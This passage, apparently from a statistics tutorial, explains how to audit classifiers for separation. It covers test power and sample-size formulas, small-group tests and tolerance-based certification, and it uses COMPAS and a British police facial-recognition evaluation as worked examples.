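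A second paper, *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information* (Steinberg, Reid and colleagues, 2020), uses classifiers that can be fitted with a single matrix calculation, which makes the estimate fast enough to recompute at every step of a model's training. It also discusses estimators based on nearest neighbours, which infer densities from the distances between similar cases and need no classifier. These are too slow to use during training, but speed matters less in an audit, which needs only one calculation.

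None of these estimates is a test in itself, and adding a standard error in the usual way does not make it one. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* studies a related CMI that conditions on a person's features instead of the true label. It shows that the influence function, which is used to calculate the standard error, vanishes when the true CMI is zero. The CMI for separation behaves the same way because it grows with the square of the gap and so is flat at zero. A normal confidence interval is therefore unreliable when the true CMI is zero, which is the hypothesis the auditor needs to test.

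Resampling avoids this difficulty. The auditor trains the classifier that uses both label and prediction on one half of the data. On the other half, the auditor calculates the average log-probability that the classifier assigns to the real attributes and to each of many sets of fair dummies. The p-value again comes from the rank of the real value among the dummy values, but here a high real value indicates a violation. If P(A | Y) is right, a badly fitting classifier lowers the test's power but doesn't raise its false alarm rate.

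## How many cases does a test need to detect a violation?

With eight cases, the auditor in the first example would have missed a 60-point gap about five times out of six. For two groups and binary predictions, a short formula gives the number of cases needed, and an auditor can use it before collecting any data.

### The power of a comparison between two rates

Take one stratum with n₁ and n₀ people from the two groups, and let r₁, r₀ and Δ again be the population rates of positive predictions and the gap between them. In large samples the sample gap is approximately normal, with mean Δ. Its standard error is the one from the z-test, with population rates in place of sample rates:

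σ = √( r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₀(1 − r₀)/n₀ )

The z-test at the 5 percent level rejects when the sample gap is more than 1.96σ from zero. If Δ is positive, the probability of this is

power ≈ Φ(Δ/σ − 1.96)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The formula leaves out the tiny chance of rejecting in the wrong direction. If the population gap is exactly 1.96σ, the power is only 50 percent, because half of all samples show a smaller gap than the population has. A power of 80 percent requires Δ/σ to be 0.84 higher, or 2.80 in total. With n people from each group, squaring and solving for n gives

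n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ r₁(1 − r₁) + r₀(1 − r₀) ] / Δ²

*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for comparing two proportions. If the false positive rates are 0.36 and 0.44, the squared sum is 7.85 before rounding, the bracket is 0.4768 and Δ² is 0.0064, so the test needs about 585 people with label 0 from each group. If half of each group has label 0, the total is 2,340 people. *Statistical primer* gives a version for the pooled z-test, which raises the 585 to 588.

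A sample of this size can detect the gap but gives only a rough estimate of it. The 95 percent confidence interval would be the sample gap plus or minus 5.6 points. To reduce that margin to 4 points, the auditor would need about 1,145 people per group.

### What raises or lowers the number

The size of the gap affects the required sample most, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed. When rates are around 40 percent, detecting a gap of 8 points requires 585 people per group, 4 points about 2,350 and 2 points about 9,400. The COMPAS gap in false positive rates, 21.4 points, requires only about 74 per group, and ProPublica had at least 20 times as many. Naqvi and colleagues recommend planning for the smallest difference that would matter. They warn against relying on published effects, which tend to be exaggerated because small studies reach significance mostly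 when they overestimate the effect. An auditor should therefore base the sample size on the smallest gap that would be unacceptable, even if earlier audits of similar systems reported larger ones.

The required sample size also depends on the rates themselves, because r(1 − r) is largest when r is 50 percent. The formula gives only about 113 people per group for detecting an 8-point gap between rates of 1 and 9 percent. That figure is rough, because a group of 113 with a 1 percent rate would have about one false positive, too few for the normal approximation.

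The number of people an auditor must collect to get enough cases depends on the share of people with each label. Stark, Hesse and colleagues (2022), in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, describe the usual calculation for comparing two diagnostic tests. In their example, a study of pancreatic cancer needs 74 people with the disease and 47 without it. If 47 percent of participants are expected to have the disease, the study must recruit 157 people to get enough with the disease and 88 to get enough without it, so it recruits the larger number.

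The imbalance is much larger for rare outcomes. Suppose a screening test detects a disease in 90 percent of sick men and 80 percent of sick women. Detecting this gap takes about 197 sick people of each sex. If 1 percent of people have the disease, a random sample needs about 39,000 people to include that many. Detecting a gap between false positive rates of 10 and 20 percent would take only about 400 people. As with the extra new arrests in the COMPAS data, oversampling one label doesn't distort the rates, so the auditor can sample sick and healthy people separately, for example from hospital records.

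The significance level and the desired power determine the multiplier, which is 7.85 in the example. The table shows how many people each multiplier requires to detect a difference between rates of 0.36 and 0.44. *The experimental design of postmortem studies* lists the multipliers for the 5 and 1 percent levels. The 2.5 percent level is the 5 percent level with a Bonferroni correction for two tests.

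| Significance level | Power | Multiplier | People with label 0 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 7.85 | 585 |
| 2.5% | 80% | 9.51 | 709 |
| 1% | 80% | 11.68 | 871 |
| 5% | 90% | 10.51 | 783 |
| 5% | 95% | 12.99 | 969 |

The conventional power of 80 percent comes from the psychologist Jacob Cohen. Naqvi and colleagues explain that he considered a Type I error about four times as serious as a Type II error, so he paired a 5 percent Type I error rate with a 20 percent Type II error rate. He meant this as a default for behavioural research. It is hard to justify for an audit of a medical or judicial system, where a missed violation may go on harming people for years. Raising the power to 95 percent requires about two thirds more cases.

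The formula also assumes that cases are independent. If patients come from a few hospitals and each hospital serves mostly one group, differences between hospitals look like differences between groups. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per hospital and ICC, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation that lies between hospitals. With 20 patients per hospital and an ICC of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95.

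### The smallest cell

The smallest combination of label and group usually limits a test's power. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that for true positive rates, the effective sample size is the number of people with label 1 in the smaller group, however large the dataset is. They audited models for 16 simulated diseases by 15 attributes, such as insurance status and income. The size of an attribute's gap only moderately predicted how often the gap was significant (rank correlation 0.56).

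Suppose the group with the false positive rate of 0.36 makes up 10 percent of the population, and half of each group has label 0. For every person in the smaller cell there are nine in the larger one, so with m people in the smaller cell the squared standard error is

0.2304/m + 0.2464/(9m) = 0.2578/m

Setting Δ/σ to 2.80 gives m = 316. The other group then contributes about 2,845 people with label 0, and the whole sample is about 6,300 people, compared with 2,340 when the groups are equally large. The smaller cell accounts for 89 percent of the squared standard error, so even an unlimited number of people from the majority would only reduce m from 316 to 283. An auditor who can choose whom to sample should take equal numbers from both groups.

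The same calculation also gives the smallest gap that a sample of a given size can reliably detect. Xi and colleagues' rule of thumb allows a z-test with 30 people in a stratum. Even if all 30 came from the smaller group and the other group were unlimited, a test around a rate of 40 percent would reach 80 percent power only for gaps of about 25 points or more.

### Power in simulated audits

A full test of separation involves two rates. Xi and colleagues run a z-test on each, and their procedure misses a violation only if both tests miss it, so its Type II error rate is the product of the two tests' Type II error rates. They checked this formula on four simulated classifiers, one of which satisfied separation. For each classifier, they drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 people and 10,000 samples of 2,000 people. The rejection frequencies matched the formula to within about one percentage point.

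However, their procedure has a Type I error rate of 9.75 percent, which makes its power look better than that of a test held to 5 percent. The table below gives the power they calculated, followed by the power of two tests held to 5 percent on the same populations. Gaps are group 1 minus group 0.

| True positive rate gap | False positive rate gap | People | Xi and colleagues' procedure | z-tests with Bonferroni correction | G-test at 5% |
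|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 points | 1,000 | 47% | 36% | 35% |
| 0 | −8 points | 2,000 | 75% | 64% | 63% |
| +8 points | −8 points | 1,000 | 78% | 66% | 74% |
| +8 points | −8 points | 2,000 | 97% | 93% | 96% |
| −5 points | +10 points | 1,000 | 79% | 68% | 73% |
| −5 points | +10 points | 2,000 | 97% | 94% | 96% |

The classifier in the first two rows has the false positive rates from the worked example, 0.36 and 0.44. A sample of 1,000 includes only 225 people with label 0 from one group and 275 from the other, so the test of false positive rates has a power of 45 percent. The remaining 2 to 3 points of the 47 percent come from samples in which only the test of true positive rates rejects, although those rates are equal. In those samples the auditor correctly concludes that separation fails but attributes the failure to the wrong rate.

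The G-test column follows from CMI. When separation fails, G has approximately a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared normal variables whose means are not all zero. The squared means add up to 2n × CMI. With two degrees of freedom, a power of 80 percent at the 5 percent level requires this sum to be 9.63, so

n = 9.63 / (2 × CMI)

A test needs about 2,900 people to detect the violation in the classifier with a gap in one rate, which has a CMI of 0.00165 nats. It needs about 1,160 for the classifier with gaps of 8 points in both rates, which has a CMI of 0.0042 nats.

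### How the number grows with classes and groups

Detecting the same CMI in a larger table takes more cases. For the earlier triage system with 48 degrees of freedom, the 9.63 becomes about 30, so the test needs about three times as many people. This holds only if every cell has enough people for the large-sample approximation.

Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, dropped that condition and asked how many cases are enough for any population. Their test receives independent cases from an unknown population and must distinguish a CMI of zero from a CMI of at least ε, with probability at least two thirds of being correct in either situation. If the CMI lies between zero and ε, either answer is acceptable.

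One method compares the real data with an artificial sample that satisfies separation. It creates each artificial case by combining one person's prediction with the group of another person who has the same label. This works well for common labels, but when a label is rare, the test needs many cases to find two people who share it.

Let K_Y be the number of labels, M the larger of the number of groups and the number of predicted classes, and m the smaller. For small ε and a moderate number of labels, the upper bound on the number of cases grows in proportion to

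K_Y^(3/4) × M^(3/4) × m^(1/4) / ε

apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of labels multiplies this by about 1.7, as does doubling M, while doubling m multiplies it by about 1.2. A binary system with two groups has 8 combinations of label, prediction and group, and Xu's occupation data have 3,600. By the formula, going from the first to the second takes about 46 times as many cases, although there are 450 times as many combinations. Estimating the probability of every combination would take a number of cases proportional to the number of combinations.

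Seyfried and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of cases that any test needs if it is to work for all populations. It matches the upper bound, again apart from logarithmic factors, when K_Y is at most about M⁴. For larger K_Y, the upper bound grows as K_Y^(7/8) × (M × m)^(1/4) / ε, and the lower bound lacks the factor (M × m)^(1/4). They conjecture that the upper bound is tight in this case too. The bounds also have different exponents when ε is large, but for Xu's data this happens only above about 0.39 nats, far more than any sensible tolerance.

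The factor 1/ε is consistent with the 1/Δ² in the formula for two rates, because CMI grows with the square of the gap. With two equally large groups and half of all predictions positive, CMI is about Δ²/2, so the G-test needs about 9.63/Δ² people. For a gap of 10 percentage points in both strata, it needs about 960 people, and for a gap of 5 points, about 3,850.

The bounds leave out constant factors, so an auditor cannot use them to decide how many people to recruit. A sample size that "grows in proportion to" 1/ε could mean 10/ε or 10,000/ε cases. For a large table, simulation is more useful. The auditor specifies a population with the smallest unacceptable violation, draws many samples of a given size from it, runs the planned test on each and counts the rejections.

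### Very small groups

Combining attributes such as race, sex and age quickly produces groups of only a few people. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing the test according to the group's size. The method was designed for statistical parity (also called independence), not separation.

The method counts positive and negative predictions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a Wald test, which is a z-test with an unpooled standard error. In tiny groups, sample rates at or near 0 or 100 percent again make the standard error far too small. In one experiment, a model predicted who earns more than $50,000 a year, and one subgroup had only two members in the test data. The Wald interval for that subgroup's gap ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for a sample of two.

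For smaller counts, the method uses a Bayesian test. It starts from a flat prior, which treats all combinations of the four underlying probabilities as equally plausible, and updates it with the observed counts. It then draws many sets of probabilities from the updated distribution and calculates the gap for each. If the range containing the middle 95 percent of these gaps excludes zero, the test reports a violation. For the subgroup of two, this range was −19.0 to +48.8 points.

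Ferrara and colleagues set their method to switch to the Wald test at a count of 30, partly because 30 is a common rule of thumb. Over all subgroups and 20 random splits of the income data, the method reported 1,159 violations when it switched at a count of 1 and 1,098 when it switched at 10. Raising the threshold above 10 hardly changed the number.

Unlike Fisher's exact test and shuffling, the Bayesian test doesn't cap the Type I error rate in every population. Suppose an auditor again has four people from each of two groups. Fisher's test rejects only if everyone in one group and no one in the other gets a positive prediction, a split of four to none. With a flat prior, the Bayesian test also rejects at three to none and four to one. If both population rates are 50 percent, one of these three splits occurs in 18 of 256 equally likely outcomes, so the Bayesian test's Type I error rate is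 7 percent.

No test can detect much with so few people. When 90 percent of the population receives a negative prediction, Ferrara and colleagues calculate that a group needs at least 35 members, all with negative predictions, before their test can find it disadvantaged. If the group's population rate were also 90 percent, the probability that all 35 would receive negative predictions is 0.9³⁵, or 2.5 percent. They call the range below such limits the "no-power" zone.

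The method extends to true positive rates if one counts only people with label 1. Ferrara and colleagues report experiments with equal opportunity in an appendix, where the intervals are wider because fewer people are counted. A test of separation would also have to cover false positive rates and correct for running two tests, and they did no experiments on that combination.

### Sample size as a measure of bias

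If large violations take few cases to detect and small ones take many, the number of cases can itself serve as a measure. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*. The more cases a test would need to detect the difference between two groups' error rates, the less biased they consider the system. For error rates e₁ and e₂ they use the formula

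N = ½ × [ (z_α + z_β) / (arcsin√e₁ − arcsin√e₂) ]²

where z_α and z_β depend on the significance level and the power. The arcsine of the square root of a sample rate has a variance of about 1/(4n) whatever the population rate is, which makes the formula simpler than the earlier one. For rates of 0.36 and 0.44 the two agree closely, at 587 and 585. Changing the significance level or the power multiplies every N by the same factor, so it never changes which of two systems counts as more biased.

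The measure can vary among pairs of error rates that have the same difference or the same ratio. In each of the first three pairs in the table, the rates differ by 10 percentage points, and in each of the last three, one rate is twice the other. The values of N are for a one-sided test at the 5 percent level with 90 percent power.

| Error rates | Difference | Ratio | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 10 points | 1.5 | 319 |
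| 10% and 20% | 10 points | 2 | 213 |
| 0% and 10% | 10 points | – | 42 |
| 20% and 40% | 20 points | 2 | 88 |
| 10% and 20% | 10 points | 2 | 213 |
| 5% and 10% | 5 points | 2 | 463 |

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues also ranked five face recognition systems by how differently they performed on Asian women and men. One system recognized 65.0 percent of the women and 79.8 percent of the men. It had the largest difference in recognition rates of the five but the smallest ratio of error rates, and it ranked second best on N.

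When gaps are small and the groups are equally large, N is approximately (z_α + z_β)² divided by four times the mutual information between prediction and group within the stratum, so the two measures rank systems almost identically. Unlike conditional mutual information (CMI), N does not depend on group shares, because its formula assumes equal samples from both groups.

The measure covers one error rate and two groups. Separation would require one N for true positive rates and another for false positive rates, and Ivrissimtzis and colleagues don't say how to combine them. They also treat the error rates as known, although sampling noise can change N enormously when the rates are close. One of the face recognition systems recognized 96.00 percent of Indian women and 96.11 percent of Indian men, which gives an N of 536,364. If the gap had been 0.22 points instead of 0.11, N would have been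 about a quarter of that.

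## What can be concluded when a test finds no violation?

When a test doesn't reject the null hypothesis, either separation holds or the sample was too small to reveal the violation. Some papers treat both cases as a pass. Xi and colleagues consider separation satisfied when both of their null hypotheses are "accepted". That word suggests the test has shown the error rates to be equal, when it has only failed to show that they differ.

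In the German Credit experiment, the tests flagged the untreated model for sex bias in 52.3 percent of the random splits. An auditor with only one split who took non-rejection to mean that separation holds would have cleared the model in the other 47.7 percent. Each split also produces a new model, so the 52.3 percent is an average over models whose violations differ in size.

A non-rejection is still some evidence for separation, and its strength depends on the test's power. A system that satisfies separation passes Xi and colleagues' procedure 90.25 percent of the time, while the German Credit models passed 47.7 percent of the time. If an auditor initially considers separation and a violation of this kind equally likely, a pass lowers the probability of the violation from 50 to 35 percent. On the larger COMPAS dataset, the tests flagged the untreated models for race and for sex in all 1,000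 runs, so a pass there would have been strong evidence against a violation of that size.

### A police test of facial recognition

A British evaluation of live facial recognition shows what can happen when non-rejection counts as a pass. The system compares the faces of people passing police cameras with a watchlist of wanted people, and raises an alert when a match score exceeds a threshold. For separation, the true label is whether a passer-by is on the watchlist, and the prediction is whether the system identifies them as someone on it.

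In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) of the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested NEC's Neoface software for London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. In July and August 2022, 405 volunteers walked repeatedly past the cameras at five police deployments. The laboratory later ran the recorded video against a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It used about 4,000 passes to measure the true positive rate, with the volunteers' own photographs added to the watchlist, and about 4,000 to measure the false positive rate without them.

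Mansfield calls a system equitable if it meets any one of three criteria: performance doesn't vary between groups, the variation is not statistically significant, or the variation is inconsequential in operation. Under the second criterion, every failure to reject the null hypothesis counts as a finding of equity, so a laboratory that tests fewer people is more likely to find a system equitable.

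At the default threshold of 0.60, the system recognized 83 percent of Black women on the watchlist and 90 percent of everyone else on it. This difference in true positive rates had a p-value of 0.051, so under the rule it counted as not significant and the system counted as equitable across ethnicity and gender. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0 to 14 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no gap and also with one twice as large as the observed 7 points.

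False positives were much rarer. The table counts the volunteers whom the system mistook at least once for someone on the watchlist.

| Match threshold | Asian | Black | White | Mansfield's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No false positives |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Not significant |
| 0.60 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Not significant |
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| Share of passes | 26% | 29% | 45% | |

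Seven falsely matched people are too few to rule out even a large disparity. If Black people's false positive rate were twice everyone else's, about three of the seven would be Black on average. An exact test rejects equal rates at the 5 percent level only if at least five are Black, which would happen about 15 percent of the time.

The seven cases are also less balanced than "not significant" suggests. None of the seven was white, although white volunteers made 45 percent of the passes. An exact test of whether false matches fell on the three ethnic groups in proportion to their passes gives a p-value of 1.7 percent. All seven were aged between 21 and 30, an age group that made 26 percent of the passes. If false matches were proportional to passes, the chance of all seven falling into any one of the study's four age groups would be about 1 in 4,000. The ethnicity result should be discounted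 somewhat because it is one of several comparisons the data allow, but the age result would remain significant after any usual correction for multiple comparisons. Mansfield doesn't name the test used to assess false positives.

The zero false positive counts at a threshold of 0.64 are also weak evidence. If the population false positive rate is r, the chance of no false positives in n passes is (1 − r)ⁿ, which stays above 5 percent until r reaches about 3/n. Black volunteers made about 1,160 passes, so their rate could have been as high as 0.26 percent. The true limit is higher because the same people passed several times. Mansfield scales results to a typical London watchlist of 10,000 people by dividing by 17.8, which turns 0.26 percent into about 1 in 6,900. The Metropolitan Police's actual rate is far lower, with 12 false alerts in a year from more than three million faces, according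 to its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* (2026). A study of this size can't compare groups at rates that low.

Later descriptions of the findings dropped the statistical qualification. A police summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, still included it, describing settings with "no statistical significance between demographic performance". In the 2026 statement, the Metropolitan Police said that the laboratory had found the system "accurate and balanced with regard to ethnicity and gender" at the thresholds the force uses (at least 0.6 and typically 0.64). An academic expert had already disputed such claims in August 2025, in The Guardian's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition*, arguing that the sample was too small to show that the new settings had removed bias.

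The argument resumed when the force published a year of operational results. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) reported that eight of the ten people the system falsely flagged between September 2024 and September 2025 were Black. The force replied that this was "based on a very small sample size" and that any imbalances were "not statistically significant".

Whether that is right depends on who walked past the cameras. If a quarter of them were Black, equal false positive rates would produce eight or more Black people among ten false alerts only 0.04 percent of the time. In an exact test, the imbalance is significant at the 5 percent level unless at least 44 percent of the people scanned were Black. The make-up of the watchlist could explain part of such an imbalance, but the deployed system would still violate separation. If ten alerts were too few to show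 a bias, they would also be too few to rule one out.

The National Physical Laboratory (2025) used the same volunteers' photographs to test another algorithm, made by Cognitec, which British police use to search a national database. The false positive rates were 5.5 percent for Black people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 0.04 percent for white people, according to the news site DIGIT. Tests on these photographs can therefore detect gaps of several percentage points, but Neoface's false positive rate at a threshold of 0.60 was only 0.3 percent overall.

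### When the sample is very large

Large samples create the opposite problem. Suppose each group's sample contains a million people with label 0, and the false positive rates are 20.0 percent in one group and 20.2 percent in the other. The standard error of the gap is 0.057 points, so z is 3.5 and the p-value is 0.04 percent. The auditor would have to report a violation, although the gap is two extra false positives per thousand people with label 0.

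Almost every useful system would fail a test for exact separation, given enough data. A model's features nearly always relate to group membership in some way that the true label doesn't fully explain, and the effects on the error rates would cancel exactly only by coincidence. Exact separation is realistic only for perfect predictors, systems that ignore people's characteristics, and systems that a developer has deliberately adjusted to achieve it. If an auditor already knows that the null hypothesis is false, the test's result depends mainly on sample size.

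### Two null hypotheses with a tolerance

The remedy is to fix a tolerance ε before the test, the largest gap that still counts as acceptable. The auditor can then test either of two null hypotheses:

- The gap is within tolerance, |Δ| ≤ ε. Rejecting this certifies a violation.
- The gap exceeds tolerance, |Δ| > ε. Rejecting this certifies near-separation.

COMPAS provides an example of a certified violation. Let the tolerance be 10 points for each rate. A gap beyond tolerance in either rate is enough for a violation, so the auditor tests each rate at the 2.5 percent level and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the gap. For false positives, this gives a lower confidence limit of

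21.4 − 1.96 × 1.61 = 18.2 points

For true positives, the limit is 16.0 points. Both limits are above 10, so the auditor can state that the violation exceeds the tolerance. This is a much stronger finding than rejecting a gap of exactly zero with a p-value below 10⁻²⁴.

To certify near-separation, the auditor has to rule out a gap above +ε and a gap below −ε. Testing each at the 5 percent level is equivalent to checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −ε and +ε. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and the sample false positive rates are 21 and 20 percent, with 1,000 people with label 0 from each group. The standard error is 1.81 points, and the interval is

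1.0 ± 1.645 × 1.81, or −2.0 to 4.0 points

The auditor can therefore certify that the difference in false positive rates is within tolerance. With only 200 people from each group, the same sample rates would give an interval from −5.6 to 7.6 points, which is too wide to certify this. An ordinary z-test would fail to reject equal rates in both cases, so its result doesn't distinguish the informative audit from the uninformative one.

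We can conclude near-separation only if the true positive rates also pass. The tests need no Bonferroni correction, because we would wrongly conclude near-separation for a system with a gap beyond tolerance only if it passed the test for that gap, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent.

If neither null hypothesis is rejected, the audit is undecided. With a tolerance of 5 points, Mansfield's result for Black women is undecided, because the 90 percent interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 13 points. Settling the question would require more data.

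A system can also violate separation and still be within tolerance. In the recidivism data that Joshi analysed, logistic regression had a false positive rate gap of 4.2 points, with a standard error of almost one point. The 90 percent interval of about 2.6 to 5.8 points excludes zero, so the rates differ, but it lies well inside a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the audit would be inconclusive.

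Showing that separation nearly holds requires a large sample, even when the population gap is zero. If false positive rates are around 20 percent, an 80 percent chance of showing that the gap is within 5 points requires about 1,100 people with label 0 in each group. For a tolerance of 2 points, it requires about 6,900.

### Certificates from empirical likelihood

Two papers from 2026 build tests of this kind on empirical likelihood, a method that makes no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. Both compare one group's average performance with a target:

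ε_G = (average of M in group G) − θ

M is any measure computed from a person's prediction and label, and the target θ is often the average over the whole population. To test a candidate value of ε_G, the method gives each case a weight. The weights must add up to one and make the weighted disparity equal the candidate value. Among all such weights, the method uses those with the largest product. Without the disparity constraint, equal weights of 1/n would give the largest product, so the more the constraint lowers the product, the less plausible the candidate value. If the candidate value is correct, then in large samples minus twice the logarithm of the ratio of the constrained product to the unconstrained one follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

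Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, use empirical likelihood for two tasks. Certification tests whether all disparities are exactly zero, and if the test doesn't reject, they "issue a certificate of fairness". This wrongly treats a failure to reject the null hypothesis as proof that it is true. In the earlier simulations, a G-test on 1,000 people had 35 percent power against an 8-point gap in false positive rates. A test with that power would certify the faulty classifier about two times out of three, and even more often with less data. Flagging tests whether a group's disparity is within a set tolerance, so rejection does certify a violation.

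The theory assumes that cases are independent, the measure M is bounded, no group is vanishingly small, and M varies within each group. Mansfield's results at a threshold of 0.64 do not meet the last condition, because every volunteer in every group had the same outcome. In simulations, Tang and colleagues found that their confidence intervals came closer to the stated coverage than bootstrap intervals, which require repeatedly resampling the data, and took several orders of magnitude less time to compute. The method also handled skewed data better than a t-test, which matters for measures such as the size of a numerical error. For a single error rate, where M is 0 or 1, the method reduces to the ordinary likelihood ratio test for a proportion.

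Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, test the null hypothesis that the disparity lies between 0 and the tolerance ε₀, in a direction that the auditor names in advance. The test statistic compares the best fit within that range with the best fit for any disparity of zero or more. If the population disparity is exactly ε₀, about half of all samples have a disparity below ε₀, so the two fits coincide and the statistic is zero. In the other half, the statistic follows the chi-squared distribution. The critical value for a 2.5 percent level is therefore the usual 5 percent value of 3.84, the square of 1.96.

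The test also yields a lower confidence limit for the disparity. A limit above ε₀ establishes a violation, while a limit between 0 and ε₀ establishes a disparity but not that it exceeds the tolerance. A limit of 0 supports neither conclusion. An auditor who suspects a disparity in the opposite direction has to run a separate test. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* offers two more sensitive variants for early warning, which miss fewer violations but produce more false alarms near the tolerance. The simulations, which include skewed and heavy-tailed data, illustrate this trade-off.

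Neither method tests separation directly, but an auditor can apply both to error rates within a label. If G is the set of Black defendants with no new arrest and M is 1 for a high rating, the average of M over G is their false positive rate. Testing separation would require such a comparison for every group and label. Both papers use statistical parity as their worked example. The COMPAS analysis in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* measures how often groups receive a positive prediction, whatever their true label. It flagged Black men under 25 for a high rate and found a lower rate than average for white women.

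Whether a test finds a violation can depend on whether it compares a group with the overall average or with another group. Among COMPAS defendants with no new arrest, the system rated 35.2 percent of all defendants and 44.8 percent of Black defendants as high risk. The rate for Black defendants is 9.7 points from the average, which is within a tolerance of 10, but 21.4 points above the rate for white defendants. The difference from the average is smaller because the average includes Black defendants, which pulls it towards their rate.

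Using white defendants' rate as the target instead would violate an assumption of *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, which is that any error in the target is negligible compared with ordinary sampling error. That rate is estimated from 1,488 people in the same dataset, so its error isn't negligible. Treating it as known would raise the lower confidence limit from 18.2 to 19.1 points. The difference is small here, but it would be large if the comparison group were the smaller one. For a gap between two groups, the ordinary interval, which includes both groups' sampling errors, is safer.

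### Who should set the tolerance?

Statistics can't determine the tolerance. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* leaves it to the "legal, ethical, or application context" and requires only that someone set it beforehand. An auditor who chooses it after seeing the results can obtain almost any verdict. A system's operator benefits from a wide tolerance, so a regulator, a court or a public body that consults the people affected is better placed to set it.

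Whoever decides how large a gap is acceptable needs to know how many people it affects. A 10-point gap in false positive rates means that, for every 10,000 people with label 0 in the worse-off group, the system wrongly flags 1,000 more than it would at the other group's rate. That is hard to defend if being flagged means a longer stay in jail, but it may not matter if it means an unwanted advertisement. The Holistic AI toolkit's default range of ±0.1 is the same in both cases. It is also useless for rare errors, because two false positive rates below 10 percent can never differ by more than 10 points.

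Police facial recognition also shows that a system can pass or fail depending on whether the tolerance is stated as a difference or a ratio. With about ten false alerts among three million faces, the false positive rates of any two large groups differ very little, so the system would meet almost any tolerance stated in percentage points. It could still exceed a tolerance stated as a ratio if Black passers-by are several times as likely as others to be wrongly flagged. A tolerance on the difference limits the extra risk to an individual, while a tolerance on the ratio limits how unequally the errors fall.

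Whether a difference in error rates matters also depends on how long errors accumulate. For a watchlist of 1,000 people and the lowest threshold in the study, Mansfield estimated false positive rates below 1 in 30,000 for every combination of ethnicity and gender. He judged the differences likely to be inconsequential unless a deployment's crowd was somewhat larger than 32,000 people. But a force that scans three million faces a year with a false positive rate of 1 in 32,000 would produce more than 90 false alerts a year, enough for a disparity between groups to show.

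The decision maker must also choose the null hypothesis, because it determines who bears the risk of an inconclusive audit. If the auditor must prove a violation, the operator can keep using the system when the sample is too small to show one. If the operator must prove near-separation, a small sample keeps the system out of use, so the operator has a reason to pay for more data. The second rule suits systems that can do serious harm, provided that the groups are large enough to make passing the test possible.

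## How do error rates change when many groups are tested, or one system is tested repeatedly?

The error rates in the previous sections apply to a single audit that compares a few groups. Suppose an auditor instead runs m independent tests, each at significance level α, on a system with no violation anywhere. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − α)^m

The chance of at least one false alarm rises quickly with the number of tests. For two independent z-tests at the 5 percent level, it is 9.75 percent. The COMPAS data divide defendants into six racial categories, two sexes and three age bands, which makes 36 groups. Comparing two error rates in each group with a known target takes 72 tests. If the system satisfies separation and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95⁷², or 97.5 percent, and the expected number is 3.6.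 An auditor may therefore find three or four groups with "significant" disparities even when the system satisfies separation.

Audits often also include larger groups, such as all women or all Black women, which contain the smaller ones. The tests then depend on each other and the formula is no longer exact, but the expected number of false alarms is still α times the number of tests.

### Any false alarm, or a share of false alarms

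The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 percent, but with 72 tests, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0007. To detect a difference between rates of 36 and 44 percent with 80 percent power, an auditor then needs about 1,335 people with label 0 from each group, compared with 585 for a single test.

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never flags fewer groups. With m tests, the auditor sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, and flags groups until a p-value exceeds its limit.

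The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure provides a weaker guarantee by limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false flags among all flags. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k groups. The table shows the results of all three methods for eight groups, with α at 5 percent.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
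|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | 0.046 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | 0.600 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

The auditor would flag six groups without a correction, one with Bonferroni, two with Holm and five with Benjamini-Hochberg. The p-value of 0.027 exceeds its Benjamini-Hochberg limit, but the auditor still flags that group because the next p-value, 0.030, is within its own limit.

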